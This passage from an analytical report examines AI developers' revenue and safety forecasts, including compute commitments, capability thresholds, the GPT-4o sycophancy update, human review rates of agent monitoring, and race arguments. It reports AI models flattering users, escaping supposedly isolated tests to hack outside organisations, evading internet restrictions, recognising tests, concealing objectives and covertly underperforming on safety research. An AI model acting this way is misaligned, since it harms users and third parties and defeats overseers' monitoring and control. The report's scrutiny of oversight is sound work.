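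The estimate rests partly on test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fitted the data about equally well. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration in October to AI, but this was a subjective judgement. It also thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

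In a public report that August, Anthropic had acknowledged a considerable speedup from AI but put it at less than twofold. According to Brinsa, a private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two, called it more likely too high than too low, and conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with the uncertainty, which the public statement left out. This is the uncertainty absorption that March and Simon described, except that here it occurred between the company and the public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

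METR is more independent than the other sources of evidence about Anthropic's progress. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for this kind of assessment, though AI companies give it access to their models. But readers can't check METR's reasoning because, according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

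Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the removed details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable motive for keeping them from competitors, but Anthropic could still show them in confidence to a second group of reviewers to see whether they reach the same estimate.

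## What have AI developers staked on their revenue forecasts?

A developer that orders compute well in advance relies on future revenue to pay for it. OpenAI and Anthropic have each signed compute contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, many times what they earned in 2026. They can pay only if their revenue keeps growing fast.

Cloud providers, which rent out computers in their data centres, have to build before they can deliver, so they want AI developers to promise years of payments. But the developers' customers mostly pay for what they use. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses paying by use. Many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 customers had contractually promised it only about $10.8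 billion of future revenue, and it was offering discounts to move more of them to fixed multi-year deals.

Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year and forecasts that its revenue will triple every year, reaching $90 billion in two years, so it signs contracts for $60 billion of compute, due in that second year. If revenue only doubles each year, it will reach $40 billion, and the developer will be $20 billion short before it has paid any staff. If revenue does triple, but only after a year without growth, it will reach $30 billion and the gap will be $30 billion. If the developer had the right to cancel a third of the order, it would owe $40 billion, which it could just pay if revenue doubled each year.

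### How much has OpenAI promised to spend?

OpenAI once had no revenue forecast. In a public interview in May 2019, Sam Altman said the company had no idea how it would make money. He had told investors that once OpenAI had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. The audience laughed, but he said he really believed it. Nobody could have tested his promise, because it had no date or amount. OpenAI nevertheless began 2026 with annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $20 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). It made that money by selling access to its models rather than by following a plan that one of them had produced.

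Press reports in 2026 put OpenAI's spending on compute at about $600 billion, $750 billion or $856 billion. The figures differ partly because some count what OpenAI has signed for and others count what it plans to spend. Mint reported in April that Altman's deals in 2025 had committed the company to about $600 billion. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI gave investors the same figure in February as a target for compute spending up to 2030. The $856 billion comes from a company presentation in July, which the Financial Times reported, and covers infrastructure as well as compute between 2026 and 2030. Stan notes that the broader category may explain part of the increase.

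*OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026) gives a more recent estimate of $750 billion for OpenAI's commitments through the end of the decade. If the reports are right, OpenAI added about $150 billion to its commitments between April and December.

In the July presentation, OpenAI forecast revenue of $350 billion in 2030, compared with about $36 billion in 2026. This requires growth of about 77% a year for four years. If revenue grew by 60% a year instead, it would reach about $236 billion in 2030, and OpenAI would take in roughly $190 billion less over the whole period. It already expected to spend $278 billion more than it received. Slower growth could therefore increase the amount it had to raise from investors and lenders to nearly $470 billion, although serving fewer customers would save it some money.

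### OpenAI's missed targets

Almost everything known about OpenAI's internal revenue targets comes from unnamed sources quoted or cited in the press. In an April 2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, such sources said OpenAI had missed its goal of a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025. They said it had also missed ChatGPT's revenue target for that year and several monthly revenue targets early in 2026, after losing customers to Google and Anthropic.

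According to the same unnamed people, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told other leaders she was worried that the company might be unable to pay for future compute if revenue didn't grow fast enough. Directors had also begun to question Altman's efforts to buy more compute. Altman and Friar replied in a joint statement that they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can", and called any suggestion that they were divided or pulling back "ridiculous". In the words Mint quotes, they did not deny that OpenAI had missed its targets or that Friar had been worried. She may have both supported the purchases and worried about them.

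A company can miss a target without having made a wrong forecast, but OpenAI seems to have planned its spending as if its revenue targets were forecasts. Mint reports that OpenAI expected to use up the $122 billion it had just raised in three years, even if it met its ambitious revenue targets. The card-terminal company made the same mistake when its finance team copied a target date into a column labelled "forecast".

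By the autumn, reports of OpenAI's revenue differed by about $20 billion. On 29 September, Axios reported from unnamed sources that its annualised revenue was almost $70 billion, up 70% since the start of the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026). Nine days later, another unnamed person told Reuters that OpenAI had given investors a September figure of almost $50 billion. Reuters' source attributed the difference to an attempt to make OpenAI's revenue comparable with Anthropic's. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic counts sales of its models through cloud partners such as Amazon.

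Reuters says that OpenAI had indicated the higher figure to investors. But Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* reports that investors calculated it themselves by adding 70% growth to an estimate of $40 billion for August, which gives $68 billion. If the 70% ran from the start of July, as Axios reported, this calculation would have counted some of the growth twice. The August estimate was also too high for this purpose because it had already been raised to match Anthropic's method, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*. OpenAI does not publish accounts, so outsiders could not have caught the error by checking them.

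In December, people familiar with OpenAI's finances said its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. Hindustan Times reports that one of them said this was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the fourth quarter, which implies an outlook of about $62 billion. They largely blamed a poor reception for a new model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI replied that its advertising business was growing rapidly and that it had ended September with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet.

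A company that misses its outlook for the current quarter by almost a fifth should put a very wide range around its revenue four years later, though two flat months can't refute a forecast for 2030. December's sales might have closed some of the gap. Reports based on leaks may also leave out targets that OpenAI beat, and its growth had accelerated in the third quarter.

Investors were already becoming more cautious. Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff* reports that OpenAI was trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after first seeking at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. If investors cut their funding when revenue falls short, OpenAI will have more trouble raising money just when it needs more of it.

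### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's commitments are easier to examine because it had to publish a prospectus before selling shares to the public. In the version filed on 26 October 2026, the company warned that it had to "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments and that it expected its growth rate to decline. It also warned that slower-than-expected growth could strain its finances and make a default more likely, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

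These warnings don't show how likely Anthropic thinks a shortfall is. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* counted 88 in Anthropic's. The facts about customers are more useful. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, and it may lose some of that revenue if it enforces the terms. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

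Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $518 billion to $900.9 billion. The lowest comes from a confidential draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw in September. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that this total covered six partners over about a decade, and that for about 80% of the spending, Anthropic either could not cancel or had to pay whether or not it used the capacity. That 80% consists of $414 billion for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and equipment leases related to the chip maker Broadcom. Most of the rest was a deal to rent computers from Elon Musk's xAI for up to $84.5 billion, most of which Anthropic could cancel with 90 days' notice.

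Later totals were higher, partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts. Its agreements with Musk's company alone had grown to as much as $120.5 billion by October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Journalists also counted different things:

- UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) relays a count by Fortune of $542 billion to $567 billion. It combines $417 billion of agreements with capacity that Anthropic had reserved for 2028 to 2031.
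- Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Updated S-1* (2026) gives $750 billion, made up of more than $600 billion already signed and up to $150 billion under negotiation. Kahn also arrives at as much as $750 billion, but by adding leases of chips to at least $475 billion of cloud contracts.
- MarketWatch estimated $807 billion by adding possible spending to firm commitments. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) notes that the October prospectus left the total blank.

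Anthropic supplied the missing figure in November, giving $895.4 billion in one revision and $900.9 billion in the next. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) describes this as purchase commitments and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure. The payments run until 2045, so the figure is not directly comparable with the earlier total, which covered a decade. According to Mint, it also excludes $150 billion to $175 billion of deals without a fixed price.

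The dates of the payments matter more than the total. Observer reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year, which would nearly cover those payments without any growth. But Anthropic would also have to pay staff and other costs, which were running at about $20 billion a year in the second quarter.

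Mint puts the amount due through 2030 at about half the total, or $450 billion. After the first $70.7 billion, the bills rise to an average of about $117 billion a year. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would be about $50 billion short every year on compute alone. If it reached $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, as Observer reports Anthropic has forecast, the company could easily pay for the compute.

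### The danger of ordering too much or too little

Dario Amodei had described this danger before Anthropic signed most of these contracts. At The New York Times' DealBook Summit in December 2025, he said a developer has to decide how much compute to buy a year or two before it knows how much it will need. It may go bankrupt if it buys too much, but has to turn customers away if it doesn't buy enough.

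Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described how a wrong revenue forecast could bankrupt an AI developer in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and would reach roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if that continued. Amodei said that a company that bought $1 trillion of compute a year on that basis would go bankrupt even if its revenue came to $800 billion. It would be ruined if its forecast was off by a year, or if revenue grew fivefold instead of tenfold. He thought tenfold growth might continue, but said he could not buy enough compute to match it.

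Demand soon exceeded Anthropic's more cautious plan. In April 2026 Mint reported that Anthropic and other AI companies were short of compute, and that the shortage had caused higher prices, outages and rationing, and had annoyed programmers whose work the models could not finish. Anthropic's revenue grew about 2.4-fold in three months, from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. Growth of tenfold a year would have meant about a 1.8-fold rise over the same period.

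Amodei had accused unnamed rivals of turning "the risk dial too far" on data centres. OpenAI told investors in a memo that his caution now looked "less like discipline and more like underestimating how fast demand would arrive". OpenAI was trying to persuade them that its own purchases had been wise, but it was right that caution had drawbacks. Anthropic later acknowledged in its prospectus that demand had consistently exceeded its available compute, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports.

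The shortage hurt Anthropic much less than a glut of the same size might have. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that the company made its first operating profit, nearly $1 billion, in the second quarter. Anthropic probably lost sales and some customers' goodwill, but nobody can count how many people would have bought more.

The developer in the earlier example faces the same choice. If $60 billion of compute can serve $90 billion of demand, it needs only about $27 billion of compute to serve $40 billion. If it orders that smaller amount, it makes about $13 billion after paying for compute, whether demand doubles or triples. If it orders the full $60 billion, it makes $30 billion if demand triples and loses $20 billion if demand doubles. The larger order therefore earns $17 billion more than the smaller one if demand triples and $33 billion less if demand doubles,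 so by the break-even rule it is worth placing only if tripling is at least two-thirds likely.

That calculation leaves out two risks. Customers who can't get enough compute may move to a rival and stay there, which makes the small order riskier than it looks. A company that can't pay its suppliers may not survive to benefit from the next year's growth, which counts against the large order.

After the shortage, Anthropic's growth slowed. Its third-quarter revenue was 47% higher than in the second quarter, and it returned to an operating loss, of $567 million, according to Financial Express. At that rate, revenue would grow between fourfold and fivefold in a year. In February, Amodei had said that such a slowdown would bankrupt a company that had bought compute for tenfold growth. Anthropic had bought far less than that, but by September its commitments were large enough that, by his reasoning,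 a more severe slowdown could bankrupt it.

### Are these bets overconfident?

A company can miss its revenue forecast without having bet foolishly, if it could absorb the shortfall. On the published figures, Anthropic has more room for error than OpenAI. Its commitments through 2030 average about $106 billion a year, roughly 1.6 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. If OpenAI's $750 billion in commitments is spread evenly over the four years from 2027, it comes to about $188 billion a year, nearly four times its annualised revenue in November. The comparison is rough, because the companies count revenue differently and OpenAI may already have paid part of the $750 billion.

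Anthropic also has a lot of money to absorb mistakes. By June 2026 it had raised about $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* treats this as evidence that the business is essentially profitable. Including bank credit, Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, and its share sale has since raised more. It could afford one year without growth, which might cost over $20 billion, but not several such years as its bills rose.

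In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers. Most of its compute went to training and research, and it can move capacity between these and serving customers. If demand fell, it could use the idle computers to train better models, but it would still have to pay for the computers, and a better model might not bring the customers back.

Some of Anthropic's financing would also become more expensive if its revenue fell short. UA.News reports that Anthropic can pay for part of its Broadcom equipment with up to $42 billion of notes, which are loans that the holder can exchange for shares. The interest rate is normally 9%, but if Anthropic does not meet certain revenue conditions, it rises to 13% and the holder may convert the notes at a 15% discount.

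Thezvi reports that Anthropic's bonds have a credit rating of BB+, one notch below investment grade. The rating is more independent than the company's own forecast, and it indicates a real risk of default without implying that default is likely.

OpenAI's bet looks more overconfident. It depends on revenue growing by about 77% a year until 2030. Unnamed insiders say the company missed targets at the end of 2025, early in 2026 and again in the fourth quarter. But OpenAI's annualised revenue more than doubled in 2026, and a company growing that fast may be right to buy ahead of demand. OpenAI could also renegotiate contracts with suppliers that would rather accept less money than lose a large customer.

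The two companies' forecasts are not independent, because the companies are competing for many of the same business customers. OpenAI lost customers to Anthropic in the spring, and Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI in the third quarter. Both could still meet their forecasts if the market grew enough. If it didn't, they would have overbuilt because both had planned to win the same customers, as had several of the telecoms companies that believed the internet traffic claim.

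Neither company has published the probability it assigns to its revenue forecast, or a range around it. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell whether the companies' leaders are too sure of their forecasts or have knowingly accepted a large risk.

If AI developers missed their revenue forecasts, investors in other companies would lose money along with the developers' own shareholders. When the press reported OpenAI's shortfall in December, shares in its backer SoftBank fell by as much as 10%, and those of two South Korean memory-chip makers fell by more than 6%. If Anthropic stopped paying for some of its leased equipment, Broadcom could owe the lenders up to about $43 billion. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, told Fortune that guarantees like Broadcom's may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

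## What have AI developers staked on their predictions about safety?

If a developer's safety forecast is wrong, people who have never used its products can be harmed, whereas most of the losses from a wrong revenue forecast fall on people who chose to invest in the developer or lend to it.

Before releasing a model, a developer tests how it behaves in thousands of situations and predicts how it will behave in the millions that customers will create. A model that takes a harmful action in one of every 1,000 tasks, on average, still has about a 5% chance of taking none in 3,000 tests. If it handled 10 million tasks a day, it would take about 10,000 harmful actions a day.

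This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, and they may not. After one of its models caused a security incident in 2026, Anthropic put two newer models through a simulation of the same events. They took harmful actions much less often than the original model, and each time they had first stated that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic was cautious about what the result meant for the real world. A more dangerous possibility is that a model passes its tests and then misbehaves in use. Pistillo and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour.

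Developers also rely on a safety forecast when they train a model. They give the model computers and software tools to practise with, so it can do damage before they decide whether to release it.

### Thresholds and the burden of proof

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, called High and Critical. OpenAI says it will not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, one way a model can reach Critical is by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turning them into working attacks without human help.

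To apply a threshold, OpenAI has to predict both what the model can do and whether the safeguards will hold. A group of its leaders recommends a decision, senior management accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. The framework therefore allows OpenAI to release a model based on a forecast that nobody outside the company has tested.

According to Rep. Lieu's office in the US Congress, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it "cannot rule out Critical capability level" for Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI tightened its controls without waiting for the kind of proof that managers had demanded before the Challenger launch. More than three weeks later, after further tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion, it would have spent those weeks developing a Critical model under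 weaker controls.

OpenAI has not always seemed to favour this approach. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, criticised a 2025 post about its safety philosophy, arguing that it tilted the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

Treating a model as dangerous until tests rule out the danger will cause some unnecessary delays. As models improve, developers may never be able to rule it out, and every release would then depend on the forecast about safeguards. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for an earlier model. If an attacker made five such requests, each with an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, there would be a 36% chance that at least one succeeded. OpenAI has other defences behind the model's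 refusals, so the risk depends on how often the refusals and the other defences all fail together. OpenAI said in its announcement that the safeguards were sufficient, but it did not give that figure.

A threshold also gives no protection if the developer applies it too late. In July 2026, before OpenAI had rated any model Critical, an internal research model attacked another company's systems during a test. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts saw this as a sign of Critical ability. They may have been wrong, because the definition requires success against many well-protected systems, but the model had done damage before OpenAI determined whether it met the definition.

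### The GPT-4o update

A model with no dangerous abilities can still behave in ways its developer did not predict. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

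OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company decided to release a model update. Its standard tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of the release tests measured. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the favourable results despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

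The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because flattery makes people like a model more. Suppose a sycophantic update has a 90% chance of doing well in such a trial and a sound one has a 60% chance. If OpenAI had initially put the chance that the update was sycophantic at 10%, the good result should have raised it to 14%. OpenAI had also started training the model on customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so both the training and the trial could favour flattery.

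Like Thiokol's engineers, the testers had a concern they could not quantify. OpenAI's review does not report how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. If this happens often, blocking every such update would hold up many good ones, but a few more days of testing would have done little harm in this case. OpenAI promised that in future it would block releases because of such judgements, even when the measurements looked good. The mistake was easier to reverse than most in this report, since restoring the old version took about a day, although OpenAI could not withdraw advice people had already followed.

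### Tests that were not contained

Developers sometimes switch off a model's safeguards to test how much it could do without them, and rely on keeping the model away from real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had reached other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that were meant to have no internet access.

Nobody had checked Anthropic's assumption that its cybersecurity tests were isolated from the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company told its models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that ran the test environments. Neither company knew. Anthropic found out when it reviewed 141,006 past test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. In six of those runs, the earliest from April, models had broken into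 the systems of three organisations. Two of the three had not noticed, as Chan (2026) also reports in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Checking before the tests whether the computers could reach the internet would have been much easier, and Anthropic accepts that careful checks of this kind could have helped to prevent the incidents.

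According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested its isolation, but its models got out through weaknesses that nobody had known about. A barrier that holds one model may not hold a more capable one, so OpenAI had to predict how capable its models were before it could safely run the tests meant to measure this.

OpenAI also had a warning in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent using the internet when it should not have been able to. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand how serious this was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI already had a system that monitored models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face, a site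 that hosts AI models and data. Like Titan's safe dives, the earlier tests that ended without an alarm were weak evidence that the barrier was sound, especially since the monitoring system was not running.

### When a check changed the decision

The incidents led both companies to halt some of their work. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day its review found the first signs of trouble. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the July incident and the early evidence about Astra. OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model, one of the new precautions, took about a fifth as much compute as running it.

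Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's decision may have been the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risks. Anthropic, by contrast, said a pause was unnecessary for its own models if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This was a conditional forecast, like the head of engineering's June launch date.

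On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got round its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. The Press Trust of India reported that the company then paused all other training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

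The GPT-6.1 decision is the best example of a developer acting on unwelcome evidence. OpenAI acted on a test before releasing the model, even though it was trying to raise money from investors. The August pause is a weaker example because it came after another company had been harmed. OpenAI then had to stop again less than a month after deciding that its new safeguards were good enough to restart the large run. But the safeguards had improved, since staff learnt of the September incident within minutes rather than weeks.

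### The four-year promise

Developers also rely on safety methods that nobody has invented yet. In July 2023, OpenAI said that AI much smarter than people might arrive within the decade, and admitted that it had no way to control such a system. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that aimed to solve the main technical problems of alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) in four years. OpenAI dedicated 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the work. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, gave the deadline as mid-2027 in the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

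In McConnell's terms, the four years were a target and the 20% was a promise. OpenAI said that success was not guaranteed but that it was optimistic, and gave no probability.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people less than a year after forming it. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites about six unnamed sources who said that the team never received anything close to 20%, and that leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more computing power. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

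One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 20% every year or 5% a year for four years. The difference was large, because the promise covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units then and its total tripled every year, five units a year would be 5% of the total in the first year, less than 2% in the second and about 0.6% in the third.

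The deadline has not passed, and other people at OpenAI kept working on alignment, so the end of the team does not prove that the target was impossible. But in September 2026, with more than three of the four years gone, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no developer had solved alignment to a sufficient degree (quoted by Pistillo and colleagues). OpenAI had by then built several generations of more capable models.

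### Leaving the research to AI

The Superalignment team planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher and then use large amounts of compute to multiply its work, rather than rely on people to solve the whole problem. Developers have begun to do something similar. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models increasingly perform its research, including its safety research. Whether this will make later models safe depends on four premises.

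The premise with the most evidence behind it is that AI will become good enough at alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to use. Pistillo and colleagues describe an Anthropic project in which AI agents designed every experiment and people only set the direction. In 2023 the Superalignment team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. However, AI has made some of its most impressive advances where a computer can check the answer, as with mathematical proofs, and there is no agreed way to check the claim that a future model will be safe.

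The AI researchers must also do the work honestly. OpenAI built a test based on the July incident to see whether models would try to break into surrounding systems instead of working on their task. An earlier model did so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This is encouraging, but OpenAI was testing for a failure it already knew about. Anthropic warned investors that its models were getting better at concealing their objectives, and that it might become less able to measure their alignment. Pistillo and colleagues add that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from one that Anthropic's researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. They also cite an OpenAI incident report titled *Covert Underperformance on Safety Research Tasks*.

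If the AI's work is not honest, people must be able to catch the errors. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and researchers can practise on models they have deliberately made untrustworthy. But people may defer to the AI they are supposed to check. Pistillo and colleagues describe a trial in which researchers secretly assigned AI agents an option to favour. The people working with the agents chose that option 86% of the time, though some would presumably have chosen it anyway.

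Good checking can make up for dishonest work, so the plan does not need both premises to hold perfectly. If there is a 20% chance that an AI researcher would distort a result, and people catch three out of four distortions, the chance of accepting a distorted result is 5%. But a model that can distort its work may also be good at hiding the distortion. If people catch only one in four, the chance rises to 15%.

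Finally, developers must wait for the results before they build something more dangerous. The 2026 pauses show that they sometimes will. But Anthropic's filing acknowledges that new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The filing also says models could pass on their flaws to the models they help build. AI that speeds up safety research will probably speed up the rest of a developer's research too, so safety may not advance relative to the rest.

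Supporters of the plan can reasonably argue that human researchers alone may not keep up with models that AI helps to build. This is a good reason to try the plan, but it does not make the plan more likely to work. A developer could use AI for alignment research and still refuse to build a more dangerous model until the results convinced outsiders. OpenAI set itself a similar standard in 2023, when it said that solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had been solved.

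### How much do people still check?

Pistillo and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, estimate from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own reports that human safety reviewers see less than 0.01% of what AI agents do inside the two companies. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million records. People review about 50 of the flagged records, or one in every one to two million of the total. OpenAI's figures imply that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its agents' coding sessions reached a human reviewer.

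The Anthropic figures cover only its most-used internal platform, and staff also see agents' work when they use it. Apollo is arguing for new disclosure rules, so it has a reason to stress how little of the work people review. The low review rates would not matter much if the automated monitors rarely missed anything serious.

Reading flagged records cannot show how much the monitors miss. Suppose 50 million records include 1,000 serious problems, and the monitors flag 900. Reviewers could read every flagged record without finding any of the other 100. If they read 50 records chosen at random, they would have about a one-in-10,000 chance of finding one of those 100. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting known flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers, much as American airport security inserts images of fake weapons into its X-ray screens.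 Apollo has tested automated monitors at both companies this way, but neither company has published a similar test of its human reviewers.

People still decide whether to release a model, but AI increasingly gathers, filters and summarises the evidence they use. Much of the uncertainty absorption that March and Simon described now happens before any person sees the results. A developer that uses one model to help judge the next is therefore also relying on its own earlier forecast that the first model was trustworthy. If a monitoring model has the same blind spot as the agents it watches, its reports will look reassuring even when the agents are misbehaving.

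## Does a forecast about rivals justify going ahead?

A developer that doubts its own safety forecast may still go ahead because it expects a rival to build the same system anyway. Its argument has three premises:

1. A rival will soon build the system, whatever the developer does.
2. If the developer stopped alone, it would not delay the system by much.
3. The outcome will be better if the developer stays in front.

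The developer concludes that it should go ahead.

Whether a forecast about rivals justifies going ahead depends on the probabilities. Suppose only the first system built could cause a disaster, and the developer thinks the chance is 10% for its own system and 15% for its rival's. If the developer stops, the risk is 15% multiplied by the chance that the rival finishes. Leaving aside the system's benefits, the developer should go ahead only if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to finish. If that likelihood is 90%, stopping leaves a risk of 13.5%, so going ahead is safer, but if it is 50%, stopping is safer because the risk falls to 7.5%. If the developer has to cut its testing to stay in front, and this raises its own risk to 14%, it should stop even if the rival is 90% likely to finish.

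### What would verify the premises?

Released models provide some evidence that rivals are close. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that models anyone can download trail closed ones by about four months on average, and adds that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led for long among paid models. Rivals can evidently match an existing system quickly, but this is weaker evidence that they would soon build one that nobody has built, because followers can study the leader's product, hire its staff and raise money on the strength of its success. To verify the first premise, someone independent would have to see the rivals' compute and training plans, and compare the developer's past forecasts about rivals with what the rivals did.

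The second premise depends on how much the followers rely on the leader, which counting projects doesn't show. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), but few of them could have afforded to train a leading model. Ord (2022) points out that all five major powers in the Second World War tried to make an atomic bomb, but only the United States had one before the war ended.

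To test the third premise, outsiders would have to compare the developers' safety records, because a developer's opinion of itself is poor evidence. If five companies each believe they are the safest, at least four are wrong. The developer would also have to use its lead to make the system safer. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing makes this harder. A developer that moves faster has less time for safety research at each level of ability, so it is more likely to build something it can't yet control.

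Acting on a forecast about a rival can make it come true. If a company doubles its spending because it expects a rival to do so, the rival may notice and double its own. The company will then count its forecast as a success, although the rival might otherwise have waited. Even a good record of such forecasts is therefore weak evidence of what rivals would do if the company held back.

### The missile gap

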